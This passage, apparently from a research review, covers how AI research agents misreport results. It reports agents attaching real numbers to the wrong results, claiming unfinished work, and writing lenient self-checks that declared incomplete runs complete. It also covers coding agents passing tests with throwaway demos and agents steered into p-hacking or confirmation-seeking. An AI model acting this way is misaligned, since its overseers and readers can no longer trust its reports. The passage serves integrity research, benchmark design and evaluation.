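| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 11 |

A paper had to meet every one of its integrity criteria to pass, and there were about 18 per paper on average. If papers had to meet only 90% of the criteria, 31 would pass instead of 21. But all 31 come from the same three models, so strict grading does not explain why the other six models did so badly.

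The most common problem was a mismatch between the paper and its code, found in 90 papers. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed. Agents may have hard-coded values more often in PRBench because they had to write each simulation from scratch with limited time and memory, whereas Lee and colleagues supplied the original code and set no time limit.

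Many of the mismatches are small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe one paper that reports 400 passes through the training data when the logs show 320, and another that reports ten repeats of an experiment when the agent ran nine. A mistake like this may not change the conclusion, but it makes the paper's account of its methods unreliable.

Some false claims come from faulty checks that agents build for themselves. In one study, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a completion check that compared the runs with that schedule instead of the original plan. The check reported all 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent relied on this result in later reviews. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient self-checks in 58 of them.

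### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

A failed integrity check does not show whether an agent invented a number or took it from the wrong place, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions. They set aside 45 that were settings, such as a chosen threshold, or text-extraction errors. The other 211 are the results described at the start of this section.

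Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the agent's files as a different quantity. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had traced. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way.

One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its new model, but the figure was the standard deviation from a different experiment. Another reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that was the baseline's value. A third presented the result of a single run as the average of three runs.

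Some of the six numbers without a source are quoted from earlier papers, and others may be calculations that the agent did while writing and never saved, so the agent did not necessarily invent them.

The labels are fairly reliable. Two members of the research team independently labelled 48 of the numbers. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.75, and it rose to 0.89 after one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules.

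### Why finding the number is not enough

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the obvious automatic test, searching the agent's files for each reported number, accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. A misattributed number is in the files by definition, so the search will find it. Chance matches are also common, because there are only 101 possible values from 0.00 to 1.00 at two decimal places, and a folder with thousands of results may contain nearly all of them.

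To measure how often wrong numbers match by chance, the researchers added 7 to the last decimal place of 1,351 reported numbers, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. About 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files.

This also casts some doubt on the four-in-five estimate. A made-up number could easily match an unrelated value, and the annotators might then label it as misattributed. For example, one paper reported an overhead factor of 1.57, which matched a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe only a few matches as unrelated in this way, and chance is a less likely explanation when a baseline's result appears under the new method's name. Still, some of the 47 numbers may be made up, so the true misattributed share could be lower than 81%.

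### A checker that compares the context

One checker also tests whether a number in the files describes the same thing as the number in the paper. It uses no language model and works in five steps.

1. It extracts each number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, along with the surrounding words. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column header and caption.
2. It lists the values in the agent's result files and logs, with the labels attached to them. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number written there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
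3. It looks for values that round to the reported number, and leaves out large blocks of raw data.
4. It scores how well the words around the reported number match each value's label.
5. It repeats the scoring with up to ten nearby false values, called *decoys*. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

The score is

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|),

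where |C| is the number of distinct meaningful words around the reported number, |C ∩ E| is how many of them also occur in the value's label, and |C ∪ E| is the number of distinct words in both together.

Suppose a paper reports that "treated mice had a mean weight of 21.47 grams". The sentence has five meaningful words, *treated*, *mice*, *mean*, *weight* and *grams*. If a result file lists 21.47 under the label "results, weight, treated, mean", three words match, and the sentence and label have six distinct meaningful words between them. The score is 3 / √(6 × 5) ≈ 0.55. The checker then tries decoys such as 21.45 and 21.49, and certifies the number if none of them scores as high.

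The checker could also certify a number from the wrong group. If 21.47 were the mean weight of the untreated mice, the label would still share *mean* and *weight* with the sentence, and the score would be 2 / √(7 × 5) ≈ 0.34, well above the threshold.

Annotators judged 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified (92%) to be traceable, including 27 of 29 on papers that the researchers had set aside until they finished developing it. Comparing words is the main protection against misattribution. The decoys protect against chance matches, and adding them cut the share of deliberately altered numbers that the checker accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%.

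Because of this caution, the checker certified only 23% of reported results, after correction for the sampling. Most of the uncertified results were traceable, but the checker could not certify them, often because the sentence contained several numbers or the files held many similar entries. An uncertified number therefore needs a closer look but is not evidence of an error.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the checker, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. In a test on numbers that the researchers had not used to tune either method, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable.

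The researchers then ran the checker on 99 submissions. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven models. Claude Opus 5.5's 14% was surprisingly low, given that it had met about 90% of the integrity criteria. The grading agent examined only a few headline numbers per paper, so Opus 5.5 may report those correctly but the rest less reliably. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because they did not label enough of the model's numbers to test it.

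### A second judge

The pass rate in *Into the Unknown* also depends on which model does the grading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge passed 6. The two models gave the same verdict on 22 of the 30.

Both judges were consistent when they graded the same paper again, so chance variation probably does not explain the gap. The researchers did not have humans settle the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards agents running on Anthropic's models, but the sample was too small to show whether it favoured them. Lee and colleagues had compared their judge with human experts, but mainly on the scientific merits of the papers.

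### Possible causes

Agents in PRBench wrote hard-coded outputs even though their instructions prohibited them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift away from their early instructions during long runs. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents setting up software sometimes replaced missing components with stand-ins. An explicit rule against this made it less common, but some agents broke the rule after quoting it, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. The samples in these experiments were small.

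Training may also teach agents to produce work that only looks finished. Developers often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass tests. If a wrong program passes, the reward reinforces the behaviour that produced it, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains. *Building to the Test* (2026) gives an example in which coding agents with access to the tests for a software library passed them with a throwaway demo and left the library itself unused or missing. Filling a results file with hard-coded values to pass a format check is similar, but the idea that training on software tests causes it is still an inference.

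Completion checklists might have a similar effect. In gwBenchmarks, agents had to try at least 20 modelling approaches for each problem. In 32 of the 87 cases with detailed records, they stopped at exactly 20, and later approaches were typically no more accurate than earlier ones. This suggests the agents were often working to complete the checklist, but it does not show that the checklist led them to invent results.

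Misattributed numbers may simply be copying errors, since an agent can have hundreds of similar results in its files when it writes the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that most of these errors would disappear if agents inserted values directly from clearly labelled result files. Long runs do not seem to be the cause. Papers from longer runs had lower integrity scores, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for which agent wrote the paper and which problem it worked on.

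### Do newer models do this less?

The best recent models seem to invent results less often. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), an early test of machine-learning research, agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of inspected cases, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues. The instructions explicitly prohibited fake data. This figure describes agents from early 2025 and is now of historical interest. It also isn't directly comparable to the 84% of submissions that failed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, where a paper could fail for misreporting the number of repeats.

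Fei and colleagues tested eight agents and found invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, 3 of 100 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. However, claims that the agent's own work did not support were almost equally common across all eight. Similarly, *Into the Unknown* found that none of Claude Opus 4.8's 15 papers presented hard-coded results as computed, but 12 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence.

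The newest models in that benchmark have improved on this as well. Numbers contradicted the evidence in only 5 of Claude Opus 5.5's papers and in none of GPT-6 Astra's. Claude Opus 5, however, did slightly worse than Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra might have benefited from grading its own papers. But the second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, also found the fewest integrity problems in papers by OpenAI's models, and the checker certified more of their numbers than any other developer's.

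Having one agent check another's work may catch some of the remaining errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a main agent gave parts of the work to other agents and was told to double-check what they returned. The researchers found five cases in which these other agents had invented or misrepresented results, all of which the main agent had caught before the final draft.

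## How can an analysis be judged when several are defensible?

*Analytic flexibility* is the freedom to choose among several defensible ways of analysing the same data. Whether a person or an agent makes the choices, they can change a result enough to reverse the conclusion. This flexibility also makes it hard to grade agents against a single answer key.

In a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams of researchers used the same football data to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. According to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), the estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the lowest estimate was that darker-skinned players were slightly less likely to get a red card, and the highest was that their odds were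 almost three times those of lighter-skinned players.

In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues reported on 73 teams that had analysed the same survey data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Some found that it did and others found the opposite. The organisers recorded the teams' decisions and characteristics, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in the results.

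A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another if the analysis stayed the same, so it doesn't include variation between analysts. Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) call this additional variation *nonstandard error*. They had 164 teams test the same hypotheses about a European futures market, and the spread between teams was about as large as the standard error of a single estimate.

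### 150 agents and the same market data

Copies of one language model have the same training, so they might agree more than people do. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, tested this with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. Each agent worked alone with the same neutral instructions. The data covered ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. For each of six questions, the agent had to choose a measure and estimate its average change per year.

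| What may have changed from 2015 to 2024 | Middle half of the estimates, % per year | Main choice behind the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency (how closely prices follow a random walk) | −0.7 to 1.7 | Which measure of efficiency |
| Quoted spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) | −6.6 to −6.2 | Trend in the spread or in its logarithm |
| Realised spread (the part of the spread that the dealer keeps) | 2.3 to 7.6 | How much weight large trades get |
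| Daily trading volume | −4.6 to 6.1 | Dollars or shares |
| Volatility within the day | 3.0 to 3.5 | Trend in volatility or in its logarithm |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −13.2 to −2.9 | Which measure of impact |

To measure trading volume, 90 agents counted dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 5%. Both results can be correct, because fewer shares changed hands but each cost more. Agents that chose the same measure gave almost identical answers, so this one choice accounted for 95% of the variation in the estimates.

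The question about the quoted spread included a definition of the measure, and all 150 agents found that the spread had fallen. They differed only over the rate. Agents that fitted a trend line to the spread itself got about −6.2% a year, and those that fitted one to its logarithm got about −6.6%.

Much, but not all, of the disagreement therefore came from vague questions. The instructions also defined the realised spread, yet estimates of it varied widely. The weighting of trades explained only about 15% of that variation, so most of it came from other choices or combinations of choices.

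The two models also tended to choose different tests of market efficiency. In an efficient market, past price changes don't help predict the next one. An analyst can test this with *autocorrelation*, the correlation between successive price changes, or with a *variance ratio*, which compares how much prices vary over longer and shorter intervals. All 50 Opus agents used a variance ratio, while 87 of the 100 Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. A scientist who runs the same model ten times may therefore get ten similar answers without learning what another model would have found.

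The agents varied less than people in how they measured change over time. All 150 fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams in the futures study calculated the change from each period to the next. The agents' instructions may have encouraged trend lines, because they included an example that reported a steady annual decline.

Gao and Xiao suggest that disagreement among agents is a lower limit on the disagreement to expect among human researchers. This is plausible for a choice such as dollars or shares, on which people would also disagree. But no human teams analysed the same data, and an agent could make a choice that no expert would. They also used other agents to convert all the estimates to the same unit, so conversion errors may have added to the spread.

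Their most practical suggestion is to run a group of agents before a study begins. The first round cost a median of $3.17 per agent. If the agents disagree as they did over trading volume, the researchers can specify the question more precisely before committing to an analysis.

### What happened when agents saw other reports

The agents then revised their work twice. First, each agent received written reviews of its report from two other agents. In response, 44% of agents changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point. But on the three vaguest questions, about as many agents moved away from the middle of the group as towards it, and the spread of estimates hardly changed on any question.

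In the second revision, every agent saw the five reports that the reviewing agents had rated highest. This had a much larger effect. Four of those reports used the same measure of price impact, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative switched to it. The spread on that question fell by 80%.

Two of the top reports measured trading volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars, although the data gave them no reason to switch. Only 14 agents kept their original measure, and the spread did not change.

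The spread more than doubled for market efficiency. Many agents adopted the variance ratio, which equals 1 in a perfectly efficient market. Those that tracked whether the ratio was above or below 1 found growth of about 5.5% a year, while those that measured only its distance from 1 found almost no change.

Agreement that results from copying is not evidence that the shared method is better. The reviewing agents also ran on the same two models as the agents they rated, so the top-rated reports may reflect those models' preferences. Someone who uses several agents to check a result should keep them from seeing each other's work until they have all finished.

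### Mapping the choices with ForkSCOPE

To explain why analysts' results differ, researchers need to know what each analyst did, but reading hundreds of scripts by hand takes too long. They can instead list the choices in advance and record how each script handles them, though the list can leave out choices that matter. Balaji and colleagues designed ForkSCOPE to build the list from the scripts themselves.

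1. A language model separates the lines of each script that make an analytic decision from those that don't, and links each decision to any sentence in the report that describes it.
2. It groups decisions that do the same thing into one *option*, even if different scripts describe them differently.
3. It groups rival options into a *fork*. The test is whether one competent analyst could do both in a single script. If so, they belong to different forks.
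4. A person settles the uncertain cases and can trace any fork back to the lines of code behind it.

In the football study, for example, an analyst can either drop players who have no skin-tone rating or fill in the missing ratings. These are alternatives at one fork. The analyst can adjust for a player's position in either case, so that decision belongs to another fork.

Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 223 analyses of the football data. Human teams wrote 19 of them, and agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 204 in an earlier experiment, which also varied the agents' instructions. ForkSCOPE found 3,946 decisions, which it reduced to 777 options at 317 forks. Few analyses reached most of these forks. To find the important ones, the researchers calculated an effective number of options for each fork,

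N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of analyses that took option i. If half the analysts choose one option and half choose another, N = 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. If 95% agree and 5% don't, N is only about 1.1. Analyses that never reach the fork count as a further option, so leaving a step out is also a choice. Balaji and colleagues call a fork *pivotal* if at least a quarter of the analyses reach it and N is above 1.5. Only 17 of the 317 forks qualified.

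Whether an agent concluded that referees were biased was most strongly linked to its method for estimating standard errors, and also clearly linked to how it handled missing skin-tone ratings. But even the agents' choices at 36 forks predicted only 29% of the variation in their verdicts on analyses left out of the fitting, and 8% of the variation in the estimated odds ratios. As in the immigration study, a detailed record of the choices left most of the variation unexplained. The links may not be causal, because agents that made one choice often made certain others too.

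There is good evidence that a list fixed in advance misses some choices. The earlier experiment sorted the agents' decisions into a set list of categories, and a third of 1,120 decisions fitted none of them. The accompanying reports were also incomplete, omitting between 7% and 9% of the decisions in the code, although this estimate roughly doubled when a different model did the reading.

ForkSCOPE has some analytic flexibility of its own. Repeated runs on identical input produced between 281 and 317 forks. Most of the differences were in rare forks, and a second complete run recovered all 18 forks that at least a quarter of the analyses had reached. Human raters also found that some forks combined separate choices, such as which variables to include and how to transform them.

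Its viewer shows which analysis decisions account for the variation in results but hides which option would raise or lower a result. This makes it harder for someone to choose options to get the answer they want.

### How unusual is one result?

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, use agents to estimate how typical a published result is among the results of analyses that someone could have run. Their method, the *agentic bootstrap*, samples different analyses of the same data, whereas an ordinary bootstrap repeats one analysis on many resampled versions of the data.

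Each agent fits about 100 statistical models in ten rounds, and the researchers keep all of them, including those the agent would have left out of a report. Reviewing agents then remove the analyses with major errors. The results of the remaining analyses form a reference distribution. If t is the published result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from that distribution, the *m-value* is

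m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}.

If 60 of 4,000 logged analyses give a result as low as the published one or lower, then m = 2 × 60 / 4,000 = 0.03. Unlike a p-value, which concerns other samples analysed in the same way, an m-value concerns other analyses of the same sample. A result with p = 0.001 and m = 0.03 is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but very few of the other analyses give a result as extreme.

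Miao and colleagues tried this on the immigration question, using 4,392 analyses that had passed review. About 71% gave a negative effect. The middle 95% of the results ran from a strongly significant negative effect (z = −5.3) to a significant positive one (z = 2.9). In effect sizes, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so a reader who saw only one of those confidence intervals would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

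The results depended most on how immigration was measured. Analyses based on the number of immigrants living in a country mostly found that immigration reduced support for welfare, while those based on the number arriving tended to find the opposite.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams. If these had been typical of the reference distribution, 5% would have had m below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people reported their results selectively.

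Another possible explanation is that agents explore a narrower range of methods than people do. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent used, and the agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment never used the most common human approach. A human result could therefore look extreme because no agent had tried the method that produced it.

The m-value also depends on how researchers build the reference distribution. Miao and colleagues told some of their agents to take a position for or against immigration, to cover more of the possible analyses. When they rebuilt the distribution with a different model and harness, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This is reassuring, but an agent's analyses are not independent, because it sees the results of each round before planning the next. The 4,392 analyses therefore contain less information than 4,392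 independent ones would.

A small m-value does not mean that a result is wrong, either. In the study of cells from six donors, if most agents mistakenly treated the cells as independent and the reviewers missed it, the correct analysis would be unusual and get a small m-value. The review step does not rule this out, since the AI reviewer agreed with the majority of three human experts on 28 of 40 sampled analyses.

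### Why one answer key can underrate an agent

The same flexibility can lower an agent's benchmark score even when the agent makes no mistakes. Suppose an analysis has three steps, each with several defensible options, and the answer key records one expert's choices. An agent always chooses a defensible option, and it matches the expert's choice with probability 0.8 at each step. If the steps are independent and every mismatch changes the answer, the grading program marks the agent right only 0.8³ = 51% of the time. With seven such steps, the figure falls to 21%.

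Suppose a weaker agent makes a defensible choice only 90% of the time at each step. It makes no mistakes in 0.9³ = 73% of its analyses, but its score is (0.9 × 0.8)³ = 37%. The score alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from mistakes and how much from disagreement with the expert.

The penalty is smaller when different choices lead to similar numbers. Both estimates of the fall in the quoted spread, 6.2% and 6.6%, would pass a test with a 10% tolerance. But a rise and a fall in trading volume could not both pass with any sensible tolerance.

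An answer key can also favour the measure that one model usually chooses. If the key for market efficiency used a variance ratio, every Opus agent would have matched it, compared with 13% of the Sonnet agents. The benchmark would make this look like a large gap in ability, when the models differed only in which measure they tended to choose.

### What the alternatives give up

Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by prescribing the method, as BixBench3 does, but the score then doesn't measure whether the agent would have chosen a good method on its own.

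Another approach, used in GeneBench-Pro, is to simulate data with one recoverable answer. This removes one of the hardest features of real research, that the data may not settle the question. A good score therefore doesn't show that an agent would recognise and report when several answers are defensible.

*Accepting a set of answers* lets a benchmark use real data and leaves the agent some freedom. *BLADE* (2024) has 12 datasets, each with a research question. It includes 536 analysis decisions, covering several justifiable approaches, and rules for matching an agent's decisions to them. It also has 188 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can tell justifiable decisions from unjustifiable ones.

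Because the score depends on the experts' list, an agent gets no credit for a sound decision that none of them thought of. The decisions that fitted no category in the football experiment suggest that this could happen often.

Accepting a set of separate answers is also safer than accepting any answer in the range between them. For trading volume, a range from −5% to 6% would include both defensible answers, but it would also accept a report of no change, which neither measure supports.

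DiscoveryBench, also from 2024, matches hypotheses instead of numbers. It compares the context, variables and relationship in an agent's finding with those in a reference finding. If the reference were that SPY's trading volume in dollars rose between 2015 and 2024, an agent that reported the same rise would match it regardless of which regression it had used. This makes the grading more tolerant of different methods but less sensitive to the size of an effect. The reference is still a single finding, so an agent that measured volume in shares would probably fail.

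Ai2, an American research institute, includes DiscoveryBench in the data analysis category of its AstaBench suite. *AstaBench* (2025) describes the suite's first round of tests, which covered 57 agents. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that in April GPT-5.5 had the best data analysis score of the newly tested models, but top scores in the category had risen only moderately since August 2025. The best overall score, which also covers literature searches, coding and whole research projects, was 58.0%, for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the models that now lead BixBench3 were tested.

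The harness affects these results too. Ai2's first-round *AstaBench* announcement reports that DataVoyager, the institute's data analysis agent, did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models. But GPT-5 did about 3% better than its predecessors in a general-purpose harness.

BiomniBench grades the agent's process. Experts write a rubric for each biomedical task, and an LLM judge uses it to score everything the agent did. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, summarises the argument for this approach. An agent can reach the right final answer by luck or from memory, and can miss it by using a valid alternative method. A rubric can give credit for the valid alternative and withhold it from a lucky or memorised answer.

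Every score then depends on a judge, which may favour the experts' usual methods or miss a mistake in the code. In AUTOMAT, the test on claims from materials science, the judge passed an agent that had chosen the wrong column and searched for a match to the published figure. *BIABench* therefore ranks agents by scores calculated against known correct results and reports the judge's assessment of their process separately.

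Finally, a study can *report a distribution* of results instead of a single answer. In a *multiverse analysis*, the analyst runs many or all of the defensible analyses and shows how the results vary. Gao and Xiao recommend this whenever agents do empirical research. It is the most honest way to present a result that depends on the analyst's choices. Agents have also made it much cheaper, and the 4,392 analyses of the immigration data cost about $100.

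But a distribution is hard to grade and easy to misread. Some of the 150 estimates of trading volume measure dollars and others measure shares, so their average would describe neither. The analyst needs to separate answers to different questions before combining them, and to decide which analyses are good enough to include. If most of those share a mistake, the centre of the distribution will be wrong.

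### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

Some apparent failures occur because the instructions and the answer key conflict. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that looks for such defects. For each task, a language model receives the instructions, the reference solution, the grading script and the description of the software environment, and checks them against one another. Its findings then go to a human expert.

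The researchers examined BixBench-Verified-50 and ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks from four scientific fields. The table gives examples of what they found.

| Benchmark | What the instructions asked for | What the reference solution or grading script did |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | An analysis of one heart-recording file | The solution read a different file |
| ScienceAgentBench | A list of drugs written as SMILES, a text code for molecular structure | The script looked for the drugs' names |
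| BixBench | The correlation between gene length and average activity | The solution first removed some genes because of their low counts |
| BixBench | A comparison of gene activity in a disease group and controls | The solution also adjusted for sex |
| BixBench | All genes whose activity differed significantly | The solution first left out two samples |

In the last three cases, an agent could follow the instructions exactly and still get an answer that differed from the answer key. Adjusting for sex and not adjusting are both defensible, but the key reflected only one of these choices.

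The audit found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's designers confirmed all of them. Seven were in the instructions, four in the reference solutions and one in a grading script. The benchmark had already passed several rounds of review, including checks by nine subject experts. There may be more defects, because nobody has a complete list to compare with the 12. Correcting the 12 raised some models' scores and lowered others', so defects don't always make agents look worse than they are.

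BixBench-Verified-50 allowed a better test of the method, because experts had already revised 17 of its 50 questions. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 problems, 21 of which were gaps in the instructions. One question asked for pathway enrichment without specifying whether to apply a threshold or rank all the genes. Another required the analyst to reduce the data to fewer components but didn't specify how many, while the answer key used 100.

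Five language models together identified 20 of the 24 problems, but the best single model found only 13. The audit cost less than $15. Several of the researchers work at Phylo, which published the revised questions, although the experts revised them without using BenchGuard.

The models also raised many false or minor alarms. Together they produced 383 findings for the 50 tasks, often reporting the same problem more than once. Of the findings that matched none of the experts' revisions, the researchers judged 24 to be strong candidates for inconsistencies, and these fell into five groups of related problems. Sorting through the unmatched findings took a person less than an hour.

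All five models flagged the removal of the two samples, one of the defects that the experts had missed. Tu and colleagues think the experts overlooked it because the person who wrote the solution had a good scientific reason to remove the samples. An agent that saw only the instructions could not have known that reason.

A third audit, of ProgramBench, is less conclusive. ProgramBench tests whether agents can rebuild computer programs from scratch. BenchGuard reported 114 likely defects in 45 of ProgramBench's 200 tasks, but its maintainers have so far confirmed only some of them.

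## Do agents favour the result that is wanted?

Agents often favour a particular result when the user asks for it, although some resist. In one study, prompts that only stated opposing beliefs led to opposing results, but other studies found small changes or none. It is less clear how often agents search for a striking result when nobody has asked for one, and no study has shown that they do this less than people do.

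*P-hacking* is trying several defensible analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result, without disclosing the others. The name comes from the usual goal, a p-value below 0.05.

### How a hidden search misleads

Suppose the biologist tests a drug that does nothing, and measures 20 unrelated things in her mice, such as weight, sleep and blood sugar. Each test has a 5% chance of giving p < 0.05 by accident. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

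1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If she reports all 20 tests, a reader can see that one significant result is about what chance would produce, but if she reports only the sleep result, with p = 0.03, the reader has no reason to doubt it.

In practice the tests are rarely independent, because p-hacking often means analysing the same outcome in slightly different ways. If every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive falls to about 42%. If the correlation is 1, all 20 tests give the same result and the chance is 5%.

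The expected number of false positives is 20 × 0.05 = 1 in all three cases, but correlated tests produce them less often and in larger groups. When at least one occurs, the average number is about 1.6 with independent tests and 2.4 with a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who sees several versions of an analysis agree may therefore mistake a single chance finding for a robust result.

Agents make such searches quick and cheap. In Miao and colleagues' work on the m-value, each run of about 100 models took roughly 15 minutes and cost $1.68. In 100 independent tests of effects that don't exist, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%.

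A user may ask an agent for a particular result, or the prompt may only show which result someone expects. An agent may also look for a significant result when the question is neutral. In all three cases, it can also go wrong simply because it is bad at statistics. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates this lack of ability from a lack of integrity, in which something other than the evidence shapes the conclusion. Researchers can test for a lack of integrity by giving an agent the same data and question several times and changing only the framing.

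### When the user asks for a result

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 640 runs covering two agents, four papers and eight prompts. According to Miao and colleagues, neutral prompts and prompts that only suggested a direction produced modest shifts, but explicit prompting could "jailbreak" the agents into inflating their estimates. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse, so the agents did not comply with every request.

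Chatbots also vary in how they respond to openly dishonest requests. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models in which simulated users made requests ranging from honest questions to academic fraud. Every model could be used to commit fraud or produce junk science, but the Claude models best resisted repeated requests for fraud. An Anthropic researcher conceived the test in a personal capacity. A request to p-hack can look more innocent than a request for a fictional paper, because each analysis may be defensible on its own.

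*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) measured how much such requests change an agent's conclusion. The study used three datasets: the football data on red cards, an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys on television news and political views. Each agent received a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, chose its own analysis, and had to state whether the data supported the hypothesis. The researchers ran four models with five sets of instructions, or *personas*, 4,946 times in total.

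A second agent, the auditor, read the full record of each run and rejected analyses with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong estimand. It passed 67% of all runs.

| Persona | What the instructions conveyed | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | No expectation | 23% |
| Enthusiastic | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
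| Confirmation-seeking | Find the strongest defensible support and present it as exploratory | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Find the strongest support and do not disclose that aim | 57% |

The strongly confirmation-seeking agents declared the hypothesis supported more often than the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points for the television data and 66 for the programming experiment. These figures compare the two extremes, so the shift from neutral instructions would be smaller. But the sceptical and enthusiastic agents differed only modestly, which suggests that most of the gap came from the instruction to search for confirmation.

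Rejecting the faulty runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. This is worrying because the auditor could read every step of the analysis, while readers of a published paper normally see only the end product. However, agents given the milder of the two confirmation-seeking personas were instructed to disclose that the analysis was exploratory. An agent that did so was advocating for a hypothesis but not p-hacking in the strict sense.

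The models also differed in how often they produced acceptable work under pressure. The auditor rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs with neutral instructions and 48% with the strongest ones, compared with 29% and 84% for Qwen3 Coder. All four models date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

### A changed verdict from similar estimates

A newer experiment suggests that asking an agent to support a hypothesis can change its conclusions more than its calculations. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave agents the survey data from the many-analyst study on immigration and the welfare state. They ran two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under three sets of instructions, and recorded whether each final report supported the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy.

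One set of instructions was neutral. A second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. A third asked it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table also shows the average share of each run's estimates that were in line with the hypothesis, meaning negative and statistically significant. The shares for the stated belief come from an earlier draft of the study, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*.

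| Instructions | Claude Code: reports in support | Claude Code: supporting estimates | Codex: reports in support | Codex: supporting estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 18.7% | 3 of 20 | 23.4% |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 18.6% | 4 of 20 | 26.5% |
| Request for supporting results | 18 of 20 | 26.0% | 5 of 20 | 24.7% |

When asked for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 90% of its reports, up from 10%. The share of its estimates that supported the hypothesis rose by only about seven percentage points, so someone who checked only the full list of estimates would have noticed little difference.

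The agent could still have p-hacked by running the same analyses and then choosing which to emphasise, which would leave the full set of estimates unchanged. With neutral instructions, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, and almost a fifth of its estimates supported the hypothesis. Most runs would therefore have had some supporting results to choose from.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. A *decision rule* states in advance what would count as support, such as significant negative effects on at least four of six survey questions. When the instructions were neutral, 9 of Claude Code's 20 plans had no decision rule. When the instructions asked for support, 12 had none, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support.

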